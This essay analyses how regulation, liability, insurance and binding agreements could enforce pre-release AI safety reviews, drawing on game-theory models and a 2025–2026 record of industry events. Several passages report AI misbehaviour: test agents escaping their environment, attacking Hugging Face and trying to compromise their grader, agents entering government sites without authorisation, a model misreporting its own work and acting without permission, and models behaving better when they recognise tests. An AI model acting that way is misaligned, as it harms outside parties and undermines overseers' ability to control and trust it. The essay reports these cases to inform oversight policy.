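# Enforcing a shared AI safety review rule through regulation, liability, insurance and binding agreements

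## What a shared safety review rule asks, and why developers are tempted to skip it

Frontier AI models are the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time. A handful of companies build them, including OpenAI (the maker of ChatGPT), Anthropic (the maker of Claude), Google, Meta and xAI. Before a company sells a new model, it normally runs a safety review, a stated set of tests and judgements on the model's dangers. The review covers questions such as whether the model could help someone make a biological weapon, or whether it would break into a network nobody asked it to touch.

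A shared safety review rule would require every covered developer to complete the same review before releasing a model or putting it to wide use inside the company. A covered developer is a company bound by the rule, usually because of its training compute, its revenue or the capability of its models. Reviews take time and the companies compete, so a developer that skips the review reaches customers before those that complete it. A developer also skips the review if it runs one too thin to count. The release-first gain is how much more a developer earns by skipping the review than by completing it. Developers will follow the rule only if skipping costs them more than this gain.

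### What a review contains and how long it takes

Developers test for dangerous capabilities to find out the most harm someone could do with a model. A model that refuses a harmful request may still have the knowledge to answer it, so OpenAI committed to building specially trained versions of its models to probe for misuse such as bioweapon development. According to Swan's *The Trials and Tribulations of an AI Arms Race*, Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, worried in 2025 that the company was not fully keeping this commitment for its most advanced models. Developers then test the safeguards around the model, such as the classifiers that screen requests, by attacking them. They also test alignment, meaning how closely the model's behavior matches what people want.

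OpenAI has described its own alignment checks as a mix of fixed tests, observation of models in real use, and AI "auditors" that look for faults. RBC-Ukraine's *OpenAI виявила сліпу зону безпеки ШІ* gives the company's reasons for wanting all three: fixed tests cover only dangers someone has already thought of, models can recognise a test and adjust their answers, and an auditor's findings depend on its access and resources. A developer can therefore complete many tests and learn little, which makes it hard to define in law when a review is "too thin to count".

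Outside evaluators do part of the work. In November 2026 OpenAI signed agreements with four of them, Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, by the blogger thezvi, reports that a team of six from Apollo will spend four months at OpenAI. The team will check whether training gave a model reasons to work against its developers, whether hard testing brings out such behaviour, whether any has occurred in internal use, and whether OpenAI could detect the reasoning behind it.

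Someone then has to decide what protections a model needs and whether it is safe enough to release. In 2025, the head of OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group decided which protections were needed, a spokesperson told the publication Obsolete. A former employee told Obsolete that people inside the company had no way to tell what OpenAI had promised or whether it had kept those promises. Anthropic told investors in its 2026 prospectus that it regularly makes judgement calls about whether a model is safe enough to release and cannot guarantee getting them right, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday*.

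Safety reviews have no standard length. OpenAI reportedly gave testers six months with GPT-4, while METR had three weeks with o3, which OpenAI released in 2025. Anthropic had its Mythos-class models in February 2026 but made them generally available only in June, once it had stronger protections against their use in cyberattacks. Until then, only a small group of cyber defence partners had access. Testing alone would need less than those four months, because part of that time went on building safeguards.

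How much a developer loses by waiting depends on how close its competitors are. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote that holding Mythos back had probably used up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead", as Constantin (2026) reports in *I take responsibility*. This is his own estimate, made while answering a critic, but it is plausible, since by his account American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. Developers also give up more progress by waiting when development is faster. METR estimated in November that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026). If that is right, a six-week wait now gives up about as much progress as a twelve-week wait would have then.

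### Publishing, reviewing and passing

Public debate often conflates three different legal duties. Suppose testing shows that a model misleads its users about what it has done.

A developer with a duty to publish a safety plan must post a document on how it handles the dangers its models pose. Publishing the plan doesn't show that the developer followed it for a particular model. California's SB 53, a 2025 state law, starts from this kind of disclosure. According to *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report (Ziosi et al., 2026), legislators left companies to design their own practices and disclose the evidence, and empowered government bodies to check the companies' claims.

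Under a duty to carry out a review, the developer must run the tests to some minimum standard. If the tests show that the model misleads people, the developer may still release it. Only a duty to pass the review stops the release until the developer fixes the fault. In November 2026 Amodei asked for legislation that includes both duties. He wants mandatory testing by government agencies or organisations they license, and a power to block models that reach certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety.

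In the strict sense, a shared review rule requires developers to carry out a safety review, but not to pass it. That is less than many people assume when they hear "mandatory testing". Still, if a company releases a system despite a bad result, a court or an insurer can later use the record of that result against it. A rule that requires developers to pass protects the public better but is harder to enforce. A developer that fails faces a delay with no end date, so it has a strong reason to pick easy tests, and someone outside the company has to be able to tell if it has.

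The difference also helps in interpreting past complaints. Swan lists several from 2025 about safety cards, the documents in which developers summarise their test results. Google released the card for Gemini 2.5 Pro weeks after the model, xAI had released none for Grok 3 when Swan wrote, and OpenAI declined to write one for GPT-4.1, saying the model was not cutting edge. These are all failures to publish, and they don't show whether the companies ran the tests. By late 2026 the most common criticism had changed to the one thezvi makes in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, that the major developers do test before release but nothing ensures that a bad result has consequences.

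### Why a willing developer may still skip

Two developers with models of similar strength may both prefer that everyone reviews, yet each has a reason to skip. If the rival reviews, a developer that skips can release weeks earlier and sign up customers before they have a choice. If the rival skips, a developer that reviews releases second, and an unreviewed model is on the market regardless. Either way, a developer does better by skipping unless someone penalises it. The rival faces the same choice, so both skip, which neither wanted. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and good intentions don't solve it because each company controls only its own release date.

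The dilemma is worse than in most markets because much of the possible harm falls on people who are neither the developer nor its customers. The developer pays for the whole review but gets only part of the benefit.

A developer doesn't have to be greedy to be tempted to skip the review. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026) pointed out that a developer that trusts itself to be more careful than its rivals has a safety reason to keep up with them. If it stops alone, a developer it considers less careful will win the race. The argument is coherent, and every developer can make it about every other.

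Amodei emphasizes an opposing pressure, which he calls a "race to the top". In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he describes asking new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which responsible practice had drawn them to Anthropic. He says those companies then "almost without fail" took more interest in the practice. He also grants that the commercial race to the bottom is "very real". His mechanism probably works for practices that outsiders can see, but a recruit or a customer cannot easily tell a thorough review from a superficial one. A developer gains little from a reputation for thoroughness if a careless rival can claim the same.

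### The record of 2025 and 2026

The best-known report of rushed testing is from April 2025, when the Financial Times wrote that OpenAI had cut safety testing from months to days (summarised in Chivers (2025), *OpenAI slashes time given to safety testing as it races to innovate*). Eight people familiar with the company's testing described the change, and some testers of o3 had less than a week. One of them blamed demand for the model and called the hurry "reckless". City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push* reported that OpenAI was trying to stay ahead of Google, Meta and xAI, and that neither Britain nor the United States had a binding rule at the time.

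The comparison is rougher than the headlines suggested. Some testers had a week, but METR had three weeks with o3, so the whole review took longer than a week. Still, METR wrote that more thorough work would probably have found further capabilities or risks. It had also tested an earlier version of the model than the one OpenAI released. OpenAI called the versions "basically identical", but outsiders could not check this. The episode is decent evidence that testing time shrank while competition increased. The claim that competition was the cause rests on the word of insiders, who were in a position to know.

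Developers showed restraint in some cases the following year, most of them after an accident. In July 2026 OpenAI was running a hacking benchmark with about 1,200 AI agents, most of them driven by an unreleased research model. According to the law firm Holland & Knight, the agents escaped their test environment, and hundreds of them attacked the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and tried to compromise the system that was grading them. A rule that applies only from public release would not have covered that model, which is the reason for extending a review rule to internal use. Even that extension has a limit, because the agents escaped during an evaluation, and evaluations are what a review consists of.

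OpenAI then paused both work on its next model and reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model improves through rewards. In September it disclosed that agents had got into government websites without authorisation, and it paused training of its most advanced models until it was confident it had additional safeguards, as Beaumont (2026) reported in *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*. A week later, on 28 September, it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra.

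That last decision is the clearest public example of a review that changed an outcome. OpenAI had planned to release the model in October. Zeff (2026) reported in the Wall Street Journal article *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns* that the model did worse than its predecessor in two respects in internal tests. It was less honest with users about what it had and hadn't done, and it pushed ahead with tasks without asking permission, sometimes turning to outside tools even where that might be unsafe. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar".

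OpenAI's decision to hold the model back reveals less about incentives than it seems to. A model that misreports its own work and exceeds its instructions is a poor product as well as a dangerous one, so OpenAI may have given up little. The announcement also came a day before AI executives were due at the White House, after a summer of embarrassing disclosures. The gap was short too, since OpenAI had released two newer models, Astra 6.2 and Sol 6.2, by 26 November, as thezvi notes in *AI #196*. A model that customers would pay for but that endangers people other than those customers would be a harder test of a developer's restraint. Anthropic's delay of Mythos comes closer to that test, but the only estimate of what Anthropic gave up is Amodei's.

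A different problem with Anthropic's later delay is that outsiders could not easily check it. On 30 November 2026 Amodei announced that the company had put off the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* objects that nobody outside had seen the original date and that Anthropic alone decides when it is ready. The blog concedes that Anthropic had already disclosed a delay in its prospectus, where a false statement carries legal risk. Anthropic's shares closed 15.9% higher that day, but this is weak evidence that investors reward caution, because an index provider was adding the stock to its global indexes at the same close, which forces some funds to buy.

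The record is also lopsided, and more reporting can't fully correct it. Companies announce their delays, but their haste becomes public only when someone leaks it, so a review that a developer quietly cut back goes unreported. None of these companies faced a penalty for skipping review, so their conduct doesn't show how large a penalty would have to be to deter skipping.

### From promises to enforcement

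One company's promise of a safety review does little to change its rivals' incentives, and may even help them by delaying a competitor for a few weeks. Anthropic warned investors that the rest of the industry might not adopt similar safety measures. Companies may also deliver less than they promised. In September 2026 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, pledged "employee-like access" for independent evaluators. Researchers complained in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that the programme OpenAI announced in November gave evaluators narrow remits and no access to the company's internal messaging. OpenAI replied that no standards for such work exist yet and that it expects to deepen the arrangement, though no outsider can force it to.

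Regulation, liability, insurance and binding agreements could each give developers a reason not to skip the review. A regulator can fine a developer once it proves that the developer skipped the review, even if no one was harmed. A regulator with blocking powers can also stop a release beforehand, either directly or by asking a court to do so. Under liability law, injured people can sue after harm has happened, and the prospect of paying damages is supposed to make developers careful in advance. Amodei wants liability to stay in force alongside regulation and thinks neither is enough alone.

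Insurers can demand a completed review before they cover a developer, or charge more without one. They also pay the claims after harm, which gives them a reason to care what the review finds. Under a binding agreement, developers commit to one another before release and accept a sanction for breaking the commitment. The parties themselves, an arbitrator or a court applies the sanction. Governments can do the same by treaty. Agreements between competitors carry a legal risk, because under American antitrust law a court might treat a joint promise to slow down as an illegal restriction of output.

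## Working out how costly skipping must be

In a fictional example, two developers, Alder and Birch, each have a new model of about the same strength almost ready to sell. If both complete the safety review, each makes a profit of $10 billion. If both skip it, each makes $8 billion, because neither gets a head start and both spend money repairing faults that a review would have caught. If only one skips it, that developer makes $14 billion and the other makes $4 billion.

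| | Birch reviews | Birch skips |
|---|---|---|
| **Alder reviews** | Alder 10, Birch 10 | Alder 4, Birch 14 |
| **Alder skips** | Alder 14, Birch 4 | Alder 8, Birch 8 |

Alder earns more by skipping review whatever Birch does. If Birch reviews, Alder earns 14 by skipping and 10 by reviewing. If Birch skips, Alder earns 8 by skipping and 4 by reviewing. The release-first gain is 4 in both cases. Birch faces the same figures, so both skip and earn 8 each, when they could have earned 10 each by both reviewing. Exchanging promises to review wouldn't change this, because if Alder believes Birch's promise, it can earn 14 by breaking its own.

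The table leaves out harm to the public, which could be far larger than the 2 that each developer loses when both skip. However large that harm is, a penalty will change Alder's choice only if it outweighs the 4 that Alder gains.

### The expected penalty

A developer that skips may never be found out, so it will discount any penalty by the chance of escaping it. If p is the probability that someone discovers and proves the skipped review, the developer pays p × penalty on average. Reviewing is at least as profitable as skipping when

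p × penalty ≥ 4.

The economist Gary Becker set out this reasoning in 1968, in a model of crime where a potential offender weighs the gain from an offence against the chance and size of the punishment. In the example it gives these minimum penalties:

| Detection probability (p) | Smallest penalty that deters | Compared with the 14 that a lone skipper earns |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 29% |
| 0.5 | 8 | 57% |
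| 0.25 | 16 | 114% |
| 0.1 | 40 | 286% |

At the exact minimum penalty, a developer is indifferent between skipping and reviewing, so a working rule needs a margin. A penalty of 10 with p = 0.5 gives an expected penalty of 5. If Birch reviews, Alder then expects 9 from skipping and 10 from reviewing. If Birch skips, Alder expects 3 from skipping and 4 from reviewing. Alder does better by reviewing in both cases, so it doesn't have to trust Birch, as it would if they had only promised each other to review.

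In Becker's arithmetic, a regulator can make up for poor detection with a larger penalty, but only if the developer can pay it. Suppose Alder can pay only the 14 it earned by skipping. Even if a court orders it to pay 40, it loses at most 14, so an expected loss of 4 requires a detection probability p of at least 4/14, or about 0.29. Below that probability, no fine can produce that expected loss.

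The condition also assumes that the developer cares only about average profit and pays any fine promptly. A fine that arrives after years of appeals deters less, especially if the company expects this release to decide who leads the market. Wrongful findings against developers that did review would raise the penalty needed, because reviewing would then give less protection against being penalized.

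### When the rule binds only one developer

Suppose the rule covers Alder but not Birch, perhaps because Birch is in another country or trained its model with slightly less computing power than the threshold. Birch faces no penalty and skips the review. Alder faces an expected penalty of at least 4 for skipping, so it reviews and earns 4, while Birch earns 14. Without any rule, each would have earned 8.

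The penalty has partly worked, because Alder has reviewed its model and customers can buy only one unreviewed model instead of two. But the rule has left Alder worse off by 4 and Birch better off by 6. Alder would now give up as much as 4 to escape coverage, by moving, training just under the threshold or lobbying for repeal. A larger fine on Alder would not fix this, because the problem is that Birch faces no penalty.

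Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, models a similar problem in which three AI companies choose how much of their computing power to spend on making models more capable. When all three race, the chance of catastrophe is 75%. It falls to 6% if a common rule slows all of them to the pace that maximises their joint payoff. If only one company slows to that pace, its rivals slow partway in response, cutting research from 50% to 35% of their computing power, and the chance of catastrophe falls to 57%. One company's restraint therefore achieves 27% of the risk reduction that the common rule would.

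Gan stresses how little that is, but it is not far below the third one might expect from restraining one company in three. A rule with partial coverage seems to have a roughly proportionate effect rather than none, though it penalizes the companies it covers. The 75% is an assumed scenario, and the restraint is on research speed, so the result applies only loosely to safety reviews.

### Why a larger shared danger does not slow the race

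Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, argues that when a disaster would hit everyone equally, fear of it does not reduce the penalty needed to stop a company from skipping review. On this argument, even a company that could be ruined by its own unreviewed model has no added reason to hold back, however severe the disaster.

His model has two players racing to deploy artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do all the thinking work people do. Whoever deploys first, the leader, pays a cost I. With probability π the system is safe and produces a prize V. The follower gets a share S of the prize and the leader keeps the rest. With probability 1 − π the system causes a catastrophe, which costs each player D. The expected payoffs are:

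- leader: (1 − S)πV − (1 − π)D − I
- follower: SπV − (1 − π)D

A player who thinks the rival is about to deploy compares leading with following. The leader's payoff minus the follower's is (1 − 2S)πV − I. The catastrophe term is the same in both payoffs and cancels, because the player suffers D whether its own system or the rival's causes the disaster. D therefore can't affect which role the player prefers, which Tan calls the cancellation effect.

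He then derives three thresholds that the prize must reach before release. Above the preemption threshold, leading is better than following. Above the survival threshold, the leader expects a profit after counting its own share of the catastrophe. Above the social threshold, release benefits the two players taken together, counting D twice. The table gives the thresholds for I = 10, π = 0.8 and S = 0 (the winner takes everything).

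| Threshold | Formula | D = 100 | D = 200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preemption | I / ((1 − 2S)π) | 12.5 | 12.5 |
| Survival | (I + (1 − π)D) / ((1 − S)π) | 37.5 | 62.5 |
| Social | (I + 2(1 − π)D) / π | 62.5 | 112.5 |

With a prize of 30 and D = 100, the leader expects 24 from the prize, minus 20 for the possible catastrophe and 10 for the cost, a loss of 6. The follower expects a loss of 20. The player deploys because leading loses 14 less than following. If D doubles to 200, the losses grow to 26 and 40, but the difference is still 14. Tan calls the range of prizes between the preemption and survival thresholds the "suicide region". The worse catastrophe widens it from 12.5–37.5 to 12.5–62.5.

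Fear of a catastrophe can even speed the race up. Suppose a player believes its own system has an 80% chance of being safe and its rival's only 75%. With D = 100, this small difference halves its preemption threshold, from 12.5 to 6.25. With D = 200, the threshold is zero, so the player would deploy even for no prize, to keep the rival from going first. A careful developer can use this argument to justify keeping up with less careful ones, and the argument gets stronger the more that developer fears a catastrophe.

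Sharing the prize raises the preemption threshold. If the follower receives 40%, the threshold rises to 62.5, the social level. Any cost that falls on the leader alone also raises the threshold, so Tan proposes a deposit that a developer forfeits if it deploys without certification.

He also predicts that a limited disaster, a "warning shot", won't slow the race unless it changes these payoffs. OpenAI's pauses after its agents attacked Hugging Face are consistent with this prediction, because much of the embarrassment and outside scrutiny fell on OpenAI rather than on its competitors and so didn't cancel out.

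The weak point of the argument is that Tan compares leading only with following, where the rival deploys, and leaves out the case where neither deploys. With a prize of 30 and D = 100, a player that expects its rival to wait would get nothing by waiting too and would lose 6 by deploying, so it should wait. The suicide region therefore exists only for players who expect their rivals to deploy. Tan acknowledges this when he describes the opponent's acceleration as the default once a race is under way.

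### When shared danger can sustain restraint

*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) drops that default. In its model, two countries simultaneously choose between a baseline pace and an accelerated pace that neglects safety. The country that reaches AGI first receives A, and the other receives a smaller amount, B. If both choose the same pace, each has an even chance of being first. If only one accelerates, the slower country's chance falls to x, less than half. If either accelerates, both lose c because of the added risk.

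If its rival keeps to the baseline, a country that accelerates gains (0.5 − x)(A − B), which is the improvement in its odds of winning multiplied by the difference in payoff between winning and losing. It also incurs the cost c. If c is smaller than the gain, both countries accelerate and the game is a prisoner's dilemma. If c is larger, neither has a reason to accelerate while the other keeps to the baseline.

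Cooperation can be stable even when the cost of misaligned AI, c, is smaller than the first-mover advantage, although people often summarise the condition as c exceeding that advantage. If winning is worth 40 more than losing and acceleration cuts the slower country's chance of winning from 50% to 30%, c has to exceed only 8. Abraham and colleagues find that mutual acceleration is also stable, because a country that expects its rival to accelerate incurs c whatever it does, and so will always accelerate. This is Tan's cancellation effect, which applies in the half of their table where the rival accelerates.

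The two models therefore differ less than their conclusions suggest. They differ in whether a player can still expect its rival to hold back. The Alder and Birch figures can show both results. Suppose that if either company skips, each loses another 5 in a shared accident.

| | Birch reviews | Birch skips |
|---|---|---|
| **Alder reviews** | Alder 10, Birch 10 | Alder −1, Birch 9 |
| **Alder skips** | Alder 9, Birch −1 | Alder 3, Birch 3 |

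If Birch reviews, Alder now earns more by reviewing (10) than by skipping (9). If Birch skips, Alder still gains 4 by skipping, whether the accident costs 50 or 500. Shared danger therefore gives a developer a reason to review only when it already believes its rival will review too.

Proof of what rivals are doing may therefore sometimes achieve what a large fine would. Abraham and colleagues make the same point about countries, which need ways to verify each other's commitments before aligned interests are of any use. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) goes further and argues that a race to superintelligence is a "trust dilemma", not a prisoner's dilemma, because the assumptions that make racing attractive also make it extremely dangerous. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) also finds that adding cumulative risks to a race model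 could create conditions for cooperation.

However, relying on this for commercial releases would be unsafe. It works only if the harm falls on the developers themselves and exceeds what they gain by releasing first, and most faults in a new model do far less harm than that to the company selling it. An expected penalty above 4 deters skipping whether or not the developers fear an accident, and whatever they believe about each other.

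### What people did in a laboratory race

People may not reason like the players in these models. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) paired up participants online, each playing a company in a technology race. In every round, both chose Safe or Unsafe development without seeing the other's choice. Safe moved a player forward one step and Unsafe one and a half. Unsafe also immediately earned 2.4 points against a Safe rival and 2 against an Unsafe one, while Safe earned 1 and 0.6 respectively. From the fifth round on, each race had a 20% chance of ending after each round, so races lasted nine rounds on average. The player in front at the end won 100 points, which tied players split.

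Each player bore only their own risk of a setback. A player who won or tied could suffer one and lose everything they had earned in the race. The chance of a setback rose with the share of rounds in which the player had chosen Unsafe, up to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90% depending on the treatment. Of the 471 people recruited, 340 finished, with 97, 104 and 139 in the three treatments.

The data supported neither of the two main predictions the researchers had registered in advance. Participants chose Unsafe about as often when the maximum risk was 90% as when it was 60%, and their appetite for risk, measured with a separate gambling task, didn't predict their choices. Behaviour did differ in a 10% treatment that the researchers added later, but the paper is inconsistent about the direction. A figure caption reports more Unsafe play at the higher risks, while the discussion and the regression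 estimates indicate less. The caption is probably wrong, since the sign of its test statistics matches the discussion.

The payoffs suggest that people can take the penalty into account and still choose Unsafe. In a nine-round race at the 90% maximum, against a rival who always plays Safe, a player expects 59 points from always playing Safe and about 12 from always playing Unsafe. But a player who chooses Unsafe just once finishes half a step ahead with only a 10% risk of a setback, and expects about 99. The penalty was severe for choosing Unsafe every round but mild for choosing it once, which was enough to win. A review rule has the same weakness if it heavily punishes a missing review but barely punishes one that is slightly less thorough than required.

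The rival's last move predicted behaviour better than the risk level did. In the main analysis of 2,888 decisions, the odds that a participant would choose Unsafe were roughly 1.8 to 2.4 times as high after the rival had chosen it, depending on which other factors the analysis included. In the preregistered model, which gives each pair its own baseline, the odds were only about 1.3 times as high, and the result narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. The effect may be smaller in that model because some pairs were more reckless than others from the start.

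The evidence on falling behind is weaker than the paper's title suggests. When both players had just chosen Safe, each step a player was ahead lowered their odds of choosing Unsafe by about a quarter, so players who were behind took more risks. This result is statistically significant only when the analysis also accounts for the player's first move. Among players who had just chosen Unsafe, the pattern disappeared or slightly reversed. All these findings about rivals and position came from exploring the data after the registered predictions had failed, so they need to be confirmed in a new experiment.

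*Humans Are More Diverse* (Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues, 2026) repeated the race with language models as the players. Fernández Domingos and Han are among the co-authors, so the study isn't an independent check. The team tested seven models in the same two-player game at the same three risk levels, and added races with three to five players. In some versions, the instructions described the company's executive as cautious, cooperative or hostile to rivals.

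Before interpreting the models' choices, Pham and colleagues checked whether the models understood the game. Models that could recite the rules often lost track of the state of the race or miscalculated expected payoffs. Some changed their choices when the researchers supplied the correct arithmetic or just relabeled the answers. The models did not share a strategy. Two models could choose Unsafe equally often and still respond differently to a rival's move or to being behind, and adding competitors had no consistent effect. Pham and colleagues call their results exploratory, and the results give little reason to use language models as stand-ins for companies when testing a penalty.

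### How much of the racing comes from competition

Gan's model can also help explain why developers race, which affects how large the release-first gain is likely to be. He separates two causes. One is the contest for customers, in which the company that arrives earlier is more likely to win a commercial prize. The other, which Gan calls the hazard externality, is that each company ignores part of the danger it creates. A catastrophe would destroy the business of all three companies, but each counts only its own loss, a third of the total. Unlike in Tan's model, the danger doesn't cancel completely, because each company's research adds some danger of its own.

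He expresses both causes as a hurdle, the amount of danger one more month of delay must remove before a company will accept the delay. Under a common rule, the hurdle is 0.0025 on his scale of cumulative hazard, which reflects only the cost of waiting for profits. For a racing company, it is about 0.083, or 33 times as high. The hazard externality adds 0.005 and the contest adds 0.075.

The contest's share of the gap in catastrophe risk depends on which cause Gan removes first, although that result seems to put nearly all the blame on the contest. Removing the contest first lowers the risk from 75% to 12%, most of the way to the 6% under a common rule. Removing the externality first lowers the risk to 33%, so much less of the gap is due to the contest. Gan also repeats the calculation with a lower starting risk.

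| Chance of catastrophe when all race | Contest's share of the gap, removed first | Removed second | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 91% | 39% | 65% |
| 25% | 69% | 20% | 44% |

The order matters because the two causes multiply each other. A head start is most tempting to a company that ignores two-thirds of the danger. The companies would spend 50% of their computing power on research with both causes present, 3.1% with only the contest, and 0.33% with only the externality.

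These percentages rest on assumptions rather than measurements, because Gan had no data on how strongly speed wins customers. He assumed that racing companies spend half of their computing power on research, then set the strength of the contest to produce that figure. The contest is therefore large partly because it has to account for everything the other causes don't. The claim that either cause alone produces far less racing is more reliable than any single percentage, but it also depends on the assumed scenario.

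Two of his other results affect how large a penalty must be. With more competitors, each company has more to gain from speed: the hurdle is 0.050 with two companies, 0.083 with three and 0.106 with four. A fine that deters two developers may therefore be too small after a third enters the market. Companies also make up for safety requirements by rushing other work. When Gan raises every company's safety spending from 5% to 25% of computing power, research rises from 50% to 75% and the risk falls only to 54%. Similarly, a developer that must wait six weeks for a review could rush the training that comes before it.

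### Where the calculation can go wrong

The players in all of these models have more information than a regulator will have. Alder and Birch know that skipping is worth 4, but a real regulator would have to estimate how many customers a developer wins by releasing early and how long those customers stay, largely from the developer's own forecasts. There is little public information to help with this. Amodei's account of what Anthropic gave up by holding back Mythos, for instance, is given in months of lead rather than dollars.

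Errors in the two estimates compound. Suppose a regulator believes the gain is 4 and p is 0.5, and sets the penalty at 8. If the gain is really 6 and p is 0.25, the penalty should have been 24, three times as high, and both developers skip the review.

The models also have few players, mostly identical. Tan's model and the one by Abraham and colleagues each have two players with the same payoffs and the same exposure to disaster. Real developers differ, and one that has fallen behind may gain much more from skipping review than the leader does. A single fixed penalty has to deter the developer with the most to gain, so it will be larger than necessary for everyone else.

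The models also leave out reputational losses, such as customers, investors or employees leaving a developer after it is caught, and the laboratory players were anonymous. Such losses would reduce the fine needed. If being caught also cost Alder 3 in lost business, a fine of 5 at p = 0.5 would deter it as much as a fine of 8 alone. But a developer suffers these losses only if it is caught, so the expected loss falls as p falls. Repeated dealings between the same companies could also deter skipping, since each could retaliate later, but only if it found out what the other had done.

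## Making a skipped review detectable

The smallest penalty that deters Alder and Birch is 40 if a regulator can prove only a tenth of skipped reviews, but 8 if it can prove half. Better detection therefore lets the rule work with a penalty developers can pay. Detection depends heavily on how legislators write the rule. They have to decide what triggers the review, what record a developer must keep and who checks that record.

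### Choosing a trigger

American state laws base their requirements on the size of the model and its developer. Illinois's Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (SB 315), which the governor signed in July 2026, applies to models trained with more than a set amount of computing power. Its heaviest duties fall on developers that, together with their affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year, according to the National Law Review. The thresholds closely follow those in California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law*, 2026), so the three laws should cover mostly the same companies.

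Training compute and revenue make enforceable thresholds because a developer already records both and can't plausibly claim it didn't notice crossing one. But they are poor measures of danger. The law firm Farella Braun + Martel, discussing the expert report behind California's law, says a small model that helps design malware deserves more scrutiny than a large one that only does business analytics.

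A trigger based on capability would cover the small model, but someone has to test a model to learn whether the rule requires testing it. A developer that doesn't want to find out can skip that first test. The two kinds of trigger work better together. A model's size determines whether its developer must run a basic set of tests, and the results determine how deep the rest of the review goes.

The rule also needs a deadline, and release is the obvious one because everyone can see it. The technology analyst Poe Zhao told The Indian Express that China's binding rules apply when a company offers a generative AI service to the public, and that some security assessments and filings must come before launch. He sees a gap when a developer publishes a model's weights, the numbers that training produces, for anyone to download and run. This may not clearly count as offering a service, and the developer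 can't recall the copies. A review rule should therefore treat publishing the weights as a release.

Internal deployment has no public date. Legislators could define "wide" internal use by how many employees have access or by what the model may do without supervision, but a developer could stay just under either threshold and nobody outside the company would know. Fixed review dates would help. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes a pilot in which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable internal models during a one-month window. METR used this access to assess the risk that AI agents inside those companies would act against their developers' wishes.

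A rule could require a review every few months of the most capable model then in use. A developer could avoid this review only by concealing the model, which is harder to excuse than disputing whether its internal use counted as "wide". A dangerous model could still run for weeks before the next review, so the rule should keep the internal-use trigger as well.

### Proving that a review took place

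To prove that it carried out a review, a developer can produce dated test logs, a record of the exact model version and a signed decision to release. The logs should include failed and abandoned tests. Otherwise, the developer could repeat a test until the model passes and keep only the last result. The signature identifies who made the decision, so that person can't later claim that nobody did.

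A developer can easily record the exact version of a model by computing a cryptographic hash of its files, a short string that changes if anyone alters a single number in them. An inspector can later compute the hash of the model on the company's servers and check whether the two match. If developers must send the hash, the logs and the decision to the regulator before release, they can't write them after release. A missing filing is then close to proof of a skipped review, provided the regulator knows which companies should have filed. Illinois will have a list of such companies, because from January 2027 large developers must keep a disclosure statement on file with the state.

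A record like this would have settled the dispute over OpenAI's o3 in 2025, when METR tested an earlier version than the one OpenAI released. OpenAI said in the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses* (2025) that outside assessors received early versions as well as the final launch candidates. Both accounts can be true, since OpenAI didn't specify which assessor received which version.

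The hash covers only the model, but developers also change the safeguards around it. Before the release of GPT-5.5, OpenAI said it had fixed a problem and that its own external testing confirmed the final configuration blocked serious cyber misuse. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, could not properly check that configuration, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026). The government had run tests, but not on what customers received. The filing should therefore also identify the filters, instructions and tools the developer will release with the model.

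Later updates raise the same problem. Illinois requires a new transparency report when a developer deploys a "substantially modified" model, but twenty small updates can produce a very different model even if none of them is substantial. Legislators can close this gap by having each update measured against the last reviewed version rather than the last version on sale.

### Judging whether the review was adequate

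A complete file can still contain a poor review, as METR's assessments of two Anthropic reports illustrate. In March, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6 and found that it generally represented the evidence clearly. In May, METR (2026) published a review of another Anthropic report, which argued that the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's models automating research and development was very low. METR's original review concluded that the report did not adequately support that claim.

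Anthropic had finished both documents, and an inspector with a checklist would have passed both. METR could tell them apart because it had experts and confidential material. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* explains that the report on automated research relied heavily on internal tests, internal monitoring and a staff survey that the public could not see. Even so, METR had found that an argument was weak, not that a model was dangerous, and another competent reviewer might have judged the argument sufficient.

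It is also hard to tell from a log whether testers stopped too early. In 2025 the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) found two security flaws in OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent. Its team at first thought attackers couldn't use them, but then combined them with a technique for hijacking AI agents and took control in about half of its attempts, according to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025). If the team had stopped after its first assessment, it would have reported in good faith that the flaws were harmless.

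Tests can also be out of date. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) describes how earlier evaluations prompted a model as if a user were asking it questions. A developer could run a test like that on an agent that operates computers and have a full record of an unsuitable test. Models may also sometimes recognise that they are being tested and behave better.

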